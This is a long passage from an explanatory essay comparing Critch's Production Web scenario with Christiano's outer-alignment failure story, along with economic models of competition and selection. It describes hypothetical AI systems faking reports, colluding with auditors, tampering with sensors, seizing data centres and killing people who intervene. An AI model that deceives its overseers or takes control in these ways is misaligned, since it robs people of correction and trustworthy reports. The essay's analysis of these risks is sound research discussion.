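Critch didn't say what these numbers measure. One natural reading is that each of a million decisions independently has a 0.9999 chance of being what the owner wants, and the result is the chance that all of them are. But the same figures imply only about 100 bad decisions in a million, and a company could survive 100 bad purchases. The calculation is more alarming if a single error is enough for disaster, or if the errors all favour the same thing, such as growth, over everything else the owner cares about. Critch also considered whether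 a nearly aligned system might correct itself and move closer to what its owner wants, but doubted that a system that started very far away could do so.

A reader gave an example of how small imperfections might combine. Two AI systems each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. Their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless struggle for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable, though each is mostly aligned. The same reader thought other people in the discussion probably had in mind a system that plans and bargains by predicting what a human would approve of on reflection. Such a system wouldn't play that equilibrium, because no human would approve of it.

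Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, but he objected that the systems in the Production Web are far from aligned. He argued that they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. In his view, the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that this is true. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" when a system keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. He compared this to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask, and who isn't excused by the fact that you could have prevented the theft by checking every day.

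Christiano's own 2018 definition of alignment depends on what a system is trying to do. Without its check-ins, the automated chief executive might honestly misjudge what the board would want, like the assistant that bought apples for an owner who preferred oranges. It would still be aligned under this definition. It would be misaligned if it knew that the board would object and went ahead because nobody was going to ask.

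Honest mistakes can explain the early part of Critch's story. A chief executive that makes thousands of quick decisions will get some of them wrong, and the board has accepted this. The ending is harder to explain that way. A system that can run a large company would know without asking that its board members don't want to starve, and an order to work faster doesn't require it to keep quiet about a famine. For the story to end the same way with aligned machines, they would have to see the disaster coming, tell their owners and still be unable to stop it.

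One commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a system that needs them is only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description seems fair. If a check-in takes a large share of the work that went into training the system, something is badly wrong with the system, and Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AI systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay easy but become too slow for a company with fast rivals. People might then keep slightly misaligned systems safe for a long period by supervising them constantly, if competition left them time.

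### Whether aligned systems would make a deal

A different reader asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't arrange the agreement themselves. One of them could explain to its board where the race was heading, propose a slowdown and approach the other companies, many of whose systems would have reached the same conclusion. Kosoy had similarly argued that people could ask aligned systems that are bad at cooperating to design systems that are better at it. Kosoy also argued that the systems would have an incentive to modify themselves if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

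Critch argued that a well-aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. In the two-board example, a binding agreement would raise both scores from 2 to 3, so aligned systems would seek one. Their success would depend on things that alignment doesn't provide, such as a way to check that the rival was still holding its meetings and a court to enforce the deal. Critch considered such bargains the way to win, and wanted additional researchers to work on them instead of on alignment.

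Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, thought governments could do the enforcing. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than 40 trillion dollars a year, and China more than 14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, the leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. These leaders are few enough to strike a bargain, and their countries could accept a large economic cost while staying ahead of smaller ones. Shulman made an exception for a world in which AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

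This argument moves the decision from the boards to governments. A company that can't risk slowing down alone might still welcome a law that slowed its rivals too. But the argument relies on governments acting in time on a warning, and Critch doubted that the change would be obvious enough to get leaders to negotiate. Critch estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that, during this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will, and a chance of at most about 3 per cent of a takeover by a single power. Shulman gave no percentages, but thought that reasonably effective intent alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

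The two estimates are compatible. Critch's 10 per cent covers every way the race could end in extinction, including cases where alignment technology doesn't work. Shulman's claim is about how much risk would remain if that technology worked. To compare them, one would need Critch's estimate of the probability of extinction if AI systems do try to serve their owners.

### Christiano's own story

Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he called similar in many ways, reminded him to put it online. "Outer" refers to a step in some approaches to alignment where developers try to choose a training signal that accurately reflects what people want. In the story, that signal is slightly wrong. Christiano made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the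 outcome worse than he expected, so the story isn't his best forecast.

It begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, design robots, manage investments and plan for war. People soon can't follow the reasoning behind the systems' decisions, so they judge them by results, such as the balance in an account or the safety of a city in a war game. Some of the early results are false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, military drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it are reassuring.

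People respond to each failure by checking more carefully and over a longer period. They penalise systems for frauds that come to light months later, and they add cameras, satellites, auditors and a second layer of auditors to check the first. These measures work, and systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually notice and dislike. But machines also build, install and maintain the new sensors, and after a while people have no independent way of checking them. People train watchdog systems to warn them of hidden dangers, but a watchdog can always produce a frightening story, and people can't tell the true stories from the false ones.

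In the end the machines find a way to keep every report good permanently, which is a perfect outcome by the only standard their training gave them. They hack or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

On the AXRP podcast, Christiano explained the pattern to its host, Filan, by comparing such a system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. Such an employee can do good work for years. If he fakes some figures, the employer can start judging his work by whether it still looks right a month later, and he stops faking them. Each fix works on every problem seen so far, so it is hard to argue for anything more drastic. But the fixes don't change the employee's motive, and in the future Christiano imagines, there are ten such employees for every human. If they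 can all gain by taking over the review process, nobody is left to report them.

Critch asked whether Christiano meant that each machine was misaligned or only the system as a whole. Christiano meant that each machine was misaligned, because each looks for a plan whose results people will judge good in hindsight, whether or not people actually get what they want. He denied that any of them were trying to help but were thwarted by how they interacted. Aligned watchdogs, for example, would have explained how the sensors were likely to fail and suggested policies to prevent it.

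| | Production Web | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* |
|---|---|---|
| What each machine is trying to do | Something opaque that once led to productive business | Make things look good to people in hindsight |
| What people see | Cheap goods from companies they can't audit | Good news from every sensor |
| What competition does | Pushes companies to automate and to trade with each other | Makes it dangerous for one country to stop alone |
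| How people lose control | Companies become too entrenched to shut down | Machines seize the sensors and the data centres |
| What produces the harm, according to the author | Competition, and the failure to agree on limiting it | Individual machines trying to bring it about |

The most important difference is in the first row. Christiano specifies his machines' objective, and the ending follows from it, because a machine whose objective is good reports has a reason to take control of the cameras. Critch leaves the companies' objectives opaque, so readers can't infer from them why the companies would neglect farmland, and competition has to explain the neglect.

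In other respects Christiano's story is also a robust agent-agnostic process. It makes no difference which machine breaks into which camera, and if people catch one fraud, the other machines learn to avoid being caught. Any machine that aims to get good reports can fill the role, whatever its job or manufacturer. But the process depends heavily on what the machines are trying to do. On Christiano's account, there would be no catastrophe if they were all trying to tell people the truth.

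Competition matters in his story too. People are frightened and for some time can still shut the factories down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. When Critch asked for the cause, Christiano answered that people could have prevented the outcome by learning to build aligned systems, making deals in advance, or having a competent world government. He said that none of these stood out in the story. But he also pointed out that the harm happened because individual machines were trying to cause it, so changing their aims was still a sensible way to prevent it.

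### A war between aligned systems

One commenter adapted Critch's Flash War to try to give Shulman an example of a catastrophe without seriously misaligned AI. The leaders of two countries hand most military decisions to AI systems, mistakenly believing the systems are very good at them. The systems sincerely try to serve their leaders but aren't good at strategy. They decide that the best way to deter an attack is to commit to instant retaliation. They explain this to the leaders and persuade them, in good faith, that it won't end in disaster. Then something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or the leaders conclude that the machines are still their best hope. Neither side can tell how determined the other is, and the fighting goes on until civilisation can't recover.

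In this version nobody betrays anyone, and by Christiano's definition the systems are aligned but incompetent. The example shows that intent alignment doesn't guarantee safety. Christiano would agree, since he accepts that AI poses many dangers beyond misalignment.

Shulman doubted that it would happen, because leaders would have to hand over control completely and irreversibly to systems that were bad at the job. An AI system powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons, without direction from human leaders, should be reasonably good at forecasting war. It might sometimes be wrong, but if its forecasts were calibrated, so that things it called 10 per cent likely happened about a tenth of the time, catastrophe shouldn't be much of a surprise on average.

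The commenter was less sure that leaders would judge the systems correctly. Military bureaucracies have been overconfident before, and leaders who had seen the systems outperform people in many fields might assume they were also better at strategy. Competition could tempt leaders to skip the tests that would show otherwise. They might also be able to take back control during a war but be afraid to, in case the pause gave the enemy a decisive advantage.

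Both sides are making claims about how evenly the abilities of AI systems develop. Shulman's reply is a good one if forecasting improves along with everything else, but the war becomes more plausible if systems become excellent at operating weapons while remaining poor at predicting how an enemy will respond. Even with an accurate forecast, leaders may prefer a policy with a 5 per cent chance of annihilation to backing down. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

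The example also supports the Production Web less well than it supports Flash War. A war can be over before anyone reconsiders, but the slower versions of the Production Web unfold over years, during which aligned systems could notice and report their mistakes.

### Removing one failure or the other

Rohin Shah reviewed the two stories together for his *Alignment Newsletter* and found them very similar and both reasonably plausible. Critch presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment, but Shah thought each story relied on both failures. He argued that if people solved either problem, or made it much less severe, neither story would be very plausible. Critch replied that he agreed.

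That reply concedes a good deal, because if intent alignment by itself would make the Production Web implausible, the story depends on misaligned AI. The reply is still consistent with Critch's claim that aligning a single system or company wouldn't be enough. It fits less well with the claim that alignment and gentler competition are both arguably necessary, since on Shah's view either one would be mostly enough to prevent the outcome.

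Shah guessed that intent alignment was the better problem for technical researchers to work on at that time, but thought that a person's own interests should usually outweigh this difference. Critch enthusiastically welcomed the second point. Critch objected that nearly everyone in the field worked on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation, but had never wanted existing alignment researchers to stop.

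Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied to Adam Shimi's enthusiastic review of Critch's post. He agreed that the post was well written and proved that some important problems have nothing to do with agency. But he thought that the biggest problems do, and that the post was therefore "a distraction from them". His objection is about the relative size of the problems, so one can accept every structural mechanism that Critch describes and still agree with Kokotajlo, if misaligned AI is likely to cause a catastrophe before any of those mechanisms takes effect.

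### The words and the facts

Some of the dispute is about the meaning of "aligned". Critch calls the automated chief executive highly aligned because it follows the board's order to hurry, while Christiano calls it misaligned because it lets the board come to harm. They could agree on how it behaves and still disagree about the label, so no experiment would settle this part of the dispute.

They also disagree about what companies will do. Critch expects companies to release an AI system once it is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, which may be well short of the reliability humanity needs to survive. Christiano worries that companies won't reach even that level, because a misaligned system can please the board and pass audits for years. He also sees a tension between Critch's view that commercial incentives will get much of the alignment work done and the Production Web,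 in which the richest companies in the world end up with machines that don't serve them.

Critch said he would change his advice to researchers if he saw large technology companies give up on making their systems do what the companies want. As Christiano's reply made clear, that would be a poor test of the Production Web, because the companies in the story try to do this and fail.

A better test would begin with AI systems whose honesty towards their owners someone had established independently. Given the chance to hide a loss that nobody would otherwise discover, for instance, they report it. Put such systems in charge of competing companies, let the owners cut back their supervision, and watch for a harm that all the owners would want to stop. There are three results worth telling apart:

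1. The systems report the harm and the owners stop it, alone or by agreement. This would support Christiano and Shulman.
2. The systems report it and the owners can't stop it, because none can afford to act first and no agreement holds. This would be the Production Web without misaligned AI.
3. The owners replace the honest systems with faster ones that hide losses. Misaligned AI would then do the damage, but competition would have put it there.

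The third result is closest to the story of the automated chief executive, and it would support Shah's view that both failures matter. It becomes more likely as the cost of an honest system to its owner rises. Few boards will give up an honest system that costs a thousandth of the company's income, and those that do will gain little. But if it costs half, companies that keep it may go out of business before they can make an agreement.

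## How fast competition erodes the position of owners who keep humans in charge

Competition can push steadily in one direction but be too weak to matter. Christiano thought he and Critch disagreed mainly about how strong it is. He considered the extra cost of achieving human values extremely low, so he thought the pressures Critch described were "too weak to do anything before the end of time" unless AI systems proved hard to align. Critch expected the cost to be high by default because competing groups would fail to coordinate.

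### Spending on people

Christiano gave an example in which the average owner in an automated economy saves and reinvests 99 per cent of income, while a more humane owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, the humane owner's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

A simple model gives a smaller loss. Assume that all income comes from capital and that everyone earns the same return, *r*. The wealth of an owner who saves a fraction *s* of income then grows at the rate *rs*. The whole economy, with an average savings rate of *S*, grows at the rate *rS*. When the economy has multiplied by *G*, the owner's wealth has multiplied by *G*^(*s*/*S*). Dividing by *G* gives the fraction of the original share that the owner still holds:

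*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

For *G* = 10,000, *s* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.99, this is 10,000^(−0.0404), or about 0.69. The owner loses about 31 per cent of their initial share, so the model supports Christiano's point more strongly than his own estimate did. At these savings rates, the share halves only after the economy has grown about 28 million-fold.

Even this probably overstates the owner's loss, because people's basic needs don't grow 10,000-fold when the economy does. Suppose the owner spends a fixed sum every year, equal to 5 per cent of their starting income, while everyone else saves everything. In effect, the owner has set aside 5 per cent of their capital to look after people and lets the rest grow at full speed, so their share never falls by more than 5 per cent. Christiano had something like this in mind when he said that a group could secure a rapidly rising quality of life for all humans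 with a small fraction of its initial wealth.

He referred Critch to Shulman's argument about colonising space, which compares a civilisation that wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives to one that only wants to expand. Shulman argued that the first could expand almost as fast as the second if it waited to create those lives until it had reached the last galaxies within range. Until then, its probes would only have to carry some extra instructions. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The argument depends on a limit to how far anyone can travel. Over an unlimited distance, any difference in speed would eventually decide the outcome.

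### Being slower

Critch accepted that supporting humans is a very small burden in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a large advantage early in a race among several powers. In the story of the automated chief executive, the boards dropped their check-ins to save time rather than money, and lost time slows a company's growth.

In a simple example, two groups of firms start at equal size. One keeps humans in charge and grows at 20 per cent a year, while the other grows at 30 per cent. After ten years, the slower group has multiplied by 6.2 and the faster one by 13.8, so the slower group holds about 31 per cent of the total. Its share falls to 17 per cent after twenty years and 8 per cent after thirty. These growth rates are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much human control would slow an automated company.

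The table compares several handicaps for a single owner who is too small to affect the growth of the whole economy.

| What the owner does differently | Part of the original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| Spends a fixed sum each year, equal to 5 per cent of starting income, while others save everything | 95 per cent |
| Saves 95 per cent of income while others save 99 per cent | 69 per cent |
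| Saves as much as others but earns a return of 9 per cent instead of 10 per cent | About 40 per cent |
| Grows at 20 per cent a year while others grow at 30 per cent | 6 per cent |

Christiano's conclusion holds if keeping humans in charge mostly reduces owners' consumption, but Critch's fear is reasonable if it slows their firms' growth. How long the handicap lasts also matters. If the slower group of firms needs only two years to learn to grow as fast as its rivals, its share drops from 50 to 46 per cent and stays there.

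Feeding people probably takes a smaller share of income as the economy grows, but waiting for them probably takes a larger share of the working day as machines get faster. A week of human review adds 2 per cent to a project that takes fifty weeks. If machines finish the same project in one week, the review doubles the time. An AI system that could reliably predict what its owners would say might make most reviews unnecessary, but this again raises the question of whether the system is aligned.

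### Why the power-seekers would win

When Christiano asked where the advantage would come from, Critch described two competing cultures, A and B. Both have advanced AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ comes to prefer efficient business to those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B agree on rules against it. A′ gains influence and makes A more productive, perhaps by developing fully automated companies, until A threatens B. By then the leaders of A can no longer restrain A′, so B lets a similar subculture develop. Each advantage is too small to alarm regulators, but they add up. The AI systems in this story do what the members of A′ want, but those members no longer protect humanity's existence.

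Christiano asked why A′ should win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain more influence later. He considered several possible advantages. A′ might use misaligned AI that B refuses to use, but Critch had said the technology was aligned with A′. A′ might consume less, but Christiano thought this effect was too small for A′ to dominate. A′ might also coordinate better because its members all want the same thing, a possibility Wei Dai had raised.

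Critch called the question central and replied that B's easiest way to gain influence will often be to copy A′ or invest in it. This increases the number of organisations like A′, which can cooperate because they all want power. Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage at that stage, but asked how it would get there, since B has a reason to copy A′ only if A′ is already better at gaining influence.

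Dai, a computer engineer, published the coordination argument in 2019 as *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Large companies have advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, partly because they have different aims and need monitoring, and this limits how large companies grow. If every worker were an AGI aligned with the chief executive, almost all of these coordination costs would disappear. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete countries unwilling to do so.

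Some of the gain from merging comes from prices. Suppose a component costs 4 to make, and a customer values the first one at 10 and a second at 6. A separate supplier that must charge the same price for each does best by charging 10, for a profit of 6, so the customer buys only one. If the supplier and the customer merge, the new company also makes the second component and gains another 2, because that component is worth 6 and costs 4.

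A company whose AI workers all wanted people to flourish would coordinate just as well as one whose AI workers were indifferent to them, so none of this favours indifference to humans. Critch tried to explain why competition would favour it, arguing that groups that bargain badly will gradually lose values that are hard to express, while simple ones such as maximising power take over. Christiano called this "a totally different claim" from Dai's.

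He also objected that the companies in the Production Web are rivals that survive by maximising their own profits. One with a monopoly would therefore charge the others whatever price was most profitable, like the separate supplier in the example. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, and competition would select against it. Because the companies don't share their gains, they can't have the advantage of a single large company.

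Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both benefited. In the example, any price between 4 and 6 for the second part would leave both sides better off. But two humane companies could make the same deal. That leaves Critch's argument that the parts of a company that bargain most successfully will be fast and have simple aims, and that these parts will slowly take over the company. The outcome then depends on how much having to consider people slows a negotiator down, which neither Critch nor Christiano estimated.

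### Who would own an automated economy

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that capital and labour have so far been complements. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so accumulating capital has tended to lower its return and raise wages. Robots that work without people would remove this limit. Capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, would then rise towards 100 per cent.

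In such an economy, people who persistently save more than others become ever richer relative to them. This is consistent with Christiano's example. He asked what share would remain after a very large but finite amount of growth, and the formula for that share approaches zero if growth never ends, however small the gap in savings. Trammell also expects the rich to earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies are often open only to large private investors. In the table above, earning 9 instead of 10 per cent reduced an owner's share more than the gap in savings did.

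Keeping most of one's share does little for people who own almost nothing. According to *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), the richest 1 per cent of Americans held 50.2 per cent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the third quarter of 2025, and the poorest half held 1.1 per cent. If the poorest half kept 69 per cent of their share, they would hold less than 0.8 per cent.

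Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect capital to receive nearly all income. In their model, production needs both physical capital and thinking. As long as some essential tasks require a human mind, human work keeps a stable share of income. Once AI can do all essential tasks, that share falls towards zero. The share going to AI software also falls towards zero, because software can spread to whatever hardware is available, which leaves computers and robots as the bottleneck.

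Growiec and colleagues also consider a scenario in which AI systems keep their own earnings and buy capital with them. Companies might grant them this authority voluntarily, under pressure to increase profits and market share. Growiec and colleagues expect the human share of the economy to shrink towards zero even if the AI systems respect human property. Their model doesn't establish this by itself, because it leaves people's saving decisions open. If human owners saved as much as the AI systems and earned the same return, their share could level off above zero. But in this scenario people run their part of the economy with their own minds and at most simple AI tools, so their part is permanently slower. People who could hire AI as capable as their rivals' would not have this disadvantage.

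Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people would stay in charge by default even if they owned all the capital at the start. A reader of Trammell's essay summarised the reasons: rapid technological change creates new forms of capital, people can't easily buy a share of everything, and AI systems will know better than humans what to buy. Each would lower humans' returns. Trammell assumes that the best AI advisers will make everyone's investment decisions, which would remove much of the disadvantage if the advisers served their clients.

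Automation may also slow itself for a time. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings pay for some of the investment in new machines, so automation can undermine its own funding if it cuts wages too quickly. They use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from physical capital and artificial labour are enough to keep automation going.

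In an invented example, an economy produces 100. Owners receive 60 and save half, workers receive 40 and save a tenth, and the next stage of automation costs 33. The owners save only 30, so they need the workers' 4 as well. If automation then lowers output to 98 but raises the owners' income to 68, they save 34 and can pay for another stage at the same cost by themselves. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can become more self-sustaining even while it reduces total output. Before breakaway, the point at which owners' savings are enough, falling wages act as a control loop that slows automation down. After it, that loop no longer stops automation. But breakaway makes automation independent only of workers' savings, and the Production Web would also have to become independent of its shareholders.

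### Whether governments could afford to intervene

Christiano's savings example leaves out taxes, which typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap he was considering. Countries with low taxes might gain ground, but he expected this to happen even more slowly and to matter much less than countries' usual losses from war.

Shulman's claim that the major powers could slow down and still stay ahead also depends on growth rates. Suppose the United States and its allies start at his figure of 40 trillion dollars a year and grow at 20 per cent, while China starts at 14 trillion and grows at 30 per cent. China would overtake them in about 13 years, while a country that started at 1 trillion and grew as fast as China would need about 46. At these illustrative rates, the major powers could ignore small holdouts for decades, but not each other, which fits Shulman's view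 that a bargain among a few of them would be enough.

Critch was less confident that governments would act in time, and so estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of a race that ends in extinction. But Critch's estimates for this outcome and for a takeover by a single power had both fallen significantly over about three years, because computer scientists were discussing bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

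Fast growth would make capital harder to tax. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then reinvests all returns in the other country. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100 per cent, this takes at most a year. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon grow too strong for others to threaten with sanctions. Trammell nonetheless regards this as a political obstacle that countries would have a strong interest in overcoming together.

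A head start might also grow by itself. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the AI research organisation Forethought, considers economies that grow faster as they get larger. In its simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output. If one country starts with an output of 10 and another with 9, the first country's output is about 12 times the second's by the time the first has grown 100-fold. Under this kind of growth, a government that slowed down early could lose far more than the calculations with constant growth rates suggest.

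But that model leaves out trade and imitation. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The leading country's companies would want to sell abroad, and much of the manufacturing would probably be in other countries. A country that slowed down to keep people in charge could therefore catch up later by copying its rivals. On Critch's account, this is dangerous because B comes to resemble A′ by copying the most competitive companies.

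## Whether the notion only renames selection pressure

When B copies the most competitive companies in A, those companies' habits spread even if the companies don't grow. Biologists and economists were studying the spread of successful variants long before 2021, so a sceptic could say that Critch has only renamed their idea.

Selection seems to explain both parts of the name "robust agent-agnostic process". The fastest-growing variant looks robust because it resumes its rise after a disturbance, and it looks agent-agnostic because it spreads regardless of who carries it or how they came by it. Critch's control loop for an economy, in which faster ways of producing things spread and slower ones disappear, is an ordinary description of selection. If the term describes nothing beyond selection, anyone who already believed in selection pressure doesn't need it.

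### Kumar's distinction

Ramana Kumar, who had commented on a draft of Critch's post, published *Intelligence or Evolution?* (2021) six months after the post appeared. The essay compares two broad explanations of how the future turns out, that someone wanted it that way or that selective forces favoured it. Kumar classes Critch's notion as an evolutionary explanation, and thanks Critch for a conversation in which a larger disagreement depended on the choice between the two.

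Kumar accepts that intelligence and evolution can both explain the same event at different scales, but treats them as exclusive to sharpen the question. An outcome is attributed to intelligence if someone was trying to produce it, and to evolution if no one was. Evolution in this sense covers much more than selection. It includes incentives and the solution concepts of game theory, and Kumar told a reader that it also includes markets. An arms race counts too, although nothing in it reproduces or dies out, so a process can be evolution in Kumar's sense without being a case of selection.

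Critch calls both the restaurant walk and Flash War RAAPs, but Kumar's test classifies them differently. The walk is a case of intelligence rather than evolution, because the walkers are all trying to reach the restaurant and they get there. Flash War ends in a war that neither country wanted, so it is a case of evolution.

Another reader described a case in which some people want X, others want to prevent it, and X happens. One can credit the winners' intelligence or say that some impersonal mechanism determined which side won. Kumar replied that it would look much more like intelligence if the same group consistently got whatever it wanted. This amounts to a substitution test of whether the outcome changes when the group's aims change.

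### What earlier writers already had

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists its own forerunners. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everyone in it hates. He answered "Moloch", a name that stands for no particular agent. Critch reports that the Production Web reminded more than one colleague of it.

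Alexander's later idea of an ascended economy (2016) is closer still. It is a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard human values, which is most of the story of the Production Web. The researchers Turchin and Denkenberger had already described such an economy as non-agentic and created by market forces. *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about how societies can get stuck in bad arrangements, and Critch interprets being stuck as being robust to attempts to get unstuck.

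Critch claims that the term "robust agent-agnostic process" adds one thing to the idea of the ascended economy. Besides the forces that keep the process running, it is meant to highlight that the steps are "somewhat agnostic as to which agent carries them out". That is a modest claim, and Alexander's question about who perpetuates the system already suggests that no single culprit matters. But the claim can be tested by supposing a different manager or bank and working out what would follow, whereas calling the system "Moloch" mostly means that no culprit was found.

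### Four ways to keep a process going

Consider an industry in which fewer companies keep humans in charge each year. At least four mechanisms could produce this trend:

- **Selection among role-fillers.** No company ever changes its policy, but those without human oversight grow faster and the others shrink or close.
- **Foreseen incentives.** Boards work out that oversight will lose them customers, and drop it before they have lost any.
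- **Imitation.** Boards copy whichever company had the best year, without working out why it did well.
- **Coordination that corrects deviations.** The companies have agreed to automate together, and they chase up anyone who is late.

An observer who only counted the companies with human oversight could not tell these mechanisms apart, but they respond to different remedies.

| Mechanism | What would stop it | Examples from Critch |
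|---|---|---|
| Selection among role-fillers | Equal growth for companies with and without oversight | Companies in the Production Web that fall behind |
| Foreseen incentives | Different pay-offs, or different expectations about rivals | Mutual deterrence; boards that drop their check-ins |
| Imitation | Secrecy, or a more attractive example to copy | B copying A′; autonomous organisations copying a rival's news sites |
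| Coordination | Persuading the group to want something else | The restaurant walk; the flight deck of an aircraft carrier |

Neither the restaurant walk nor mutual deterrence requires selection. On the walk, the straggler hurries because everyone wants to eat together. Nobody drops out for walking slowly, and fast walkers don't multiply. In mutual deterrence, each country threatens the other because it expects to be worse off if it doesn't, and the war at the end of Critch's story leaves no survivors whose habits could spread. Selection may have played a part earlier, if countries that made no threats were conquered long ago, but the story doesn't depend on this.

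The Production Web mixes the mechanisms, sometimes within a sentence. Companies that don't automate "begin to fall behind", which is selection, and this puts pressure on all the others to automate, which is an incentive. In version 1c, strict countries either loosen their rules or lose significance. In version 1d, around day 90, one autonomous organisation's news sites begin leaking information about companies. Over days 120 to 180, others notice that this works and set up their own. This is imitation, which can happen without anyone going out of business.

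One of Critch's examples, in which engineers patch tightly coupled systems by adding more coupling, fits the scheme badly. Nobody copies anyone or disappears, and the engineers may not foresee the next fault. The list of four mechanisms is therefore incomplete.

### Splitting one year's change in two

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates selection from other kinds of change. Give each company a number *z*, equal to 1 if humans oversee it and 0 if they don't, and let *w* be the factor by which the company grows in a year. A bar over a letter means the average over all companies. Then:

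Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The left side is the change in the average of *z*, weighted by company size. The first term on the right measures selection, using the covariance (Cov), which is negative here if companies with oversight grow more slowly. The second term measures change within companies, weighted by their growth, where E means an average and Δ*z* is the change inside a single company.

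Suppose that all companies start at the same size. Half keep human oversight and grow by 20 per cent in a year, and the other half grow by 30 per cent. During the year, a tenth of the companies with oversight drop it, too late to affect their growth. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Average growth w̄ is 1.25.
2. The average of *w* times *z* is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Subtracting 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 gives a covariance of −0.025. Dividing by 1.25 gives −0.02 for selection.
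3. The companies that switch are 5 per cent of the total, each with growth of 1.2 and a change of −1. That gives −0.06, and dividing by 1.25 gives −0.048 for changes within companies.

The total is −0.068, so the share of the industry under human oversight falls from 50 to 43.2 per cent. Selection accounts for less than a third of the fall. At these growth rates, changes within companies outweigh selection once more than about 4 per cent of the overseen companies switch in a year. If a tenth of those remaining switched every year, overseen companies would hold about 10 per cent of the industry after ten years, compared with 31 per cent from the difference in growth alone.

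Changes within companies can also counteract selection. If no company dropped oversight and one in twenty of those without it adopted it, the second term would be +0.026. The overseen share would rise slightly even though selection still favored companies without oversight.

The sceptic may insist that the −0.048 is also selection, on a smaller scale. If one counts AI systems in use instead of companies, a board that replaces a system that has check-ins with one that lacks them has removed one variant and spread another. The same decision then moves from the second term of the equation to the first. One can usually find selection by counting smaller units. But here the board does the selecting and knows what it is choosing. Calling its decision "selection" extends the label to a foreseen incentive and hides the difference that mattered for the remedy.

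### Markets in which it hardly matters who acts

Economists found agent-agnostic outcomes long before Critch, and only some of them depend on selection. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that an economy selects companies by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning or motive produced them. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller has planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveller has changed course.

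Alchian noted that such a prediction is about the set of surviving companies, which will have different characteristics even if no individual company changes. In the Price equation, this corresponds to the first term (selection) without the second (change within companies). He treated pure chance as an extreme case and then added imitation and trial and error, so his full account isn't selection alone either.

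He also warned against treating survival as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Similarly, a company that has kept its human managers for decades may only have been lucky, and so may one that has done well without them.

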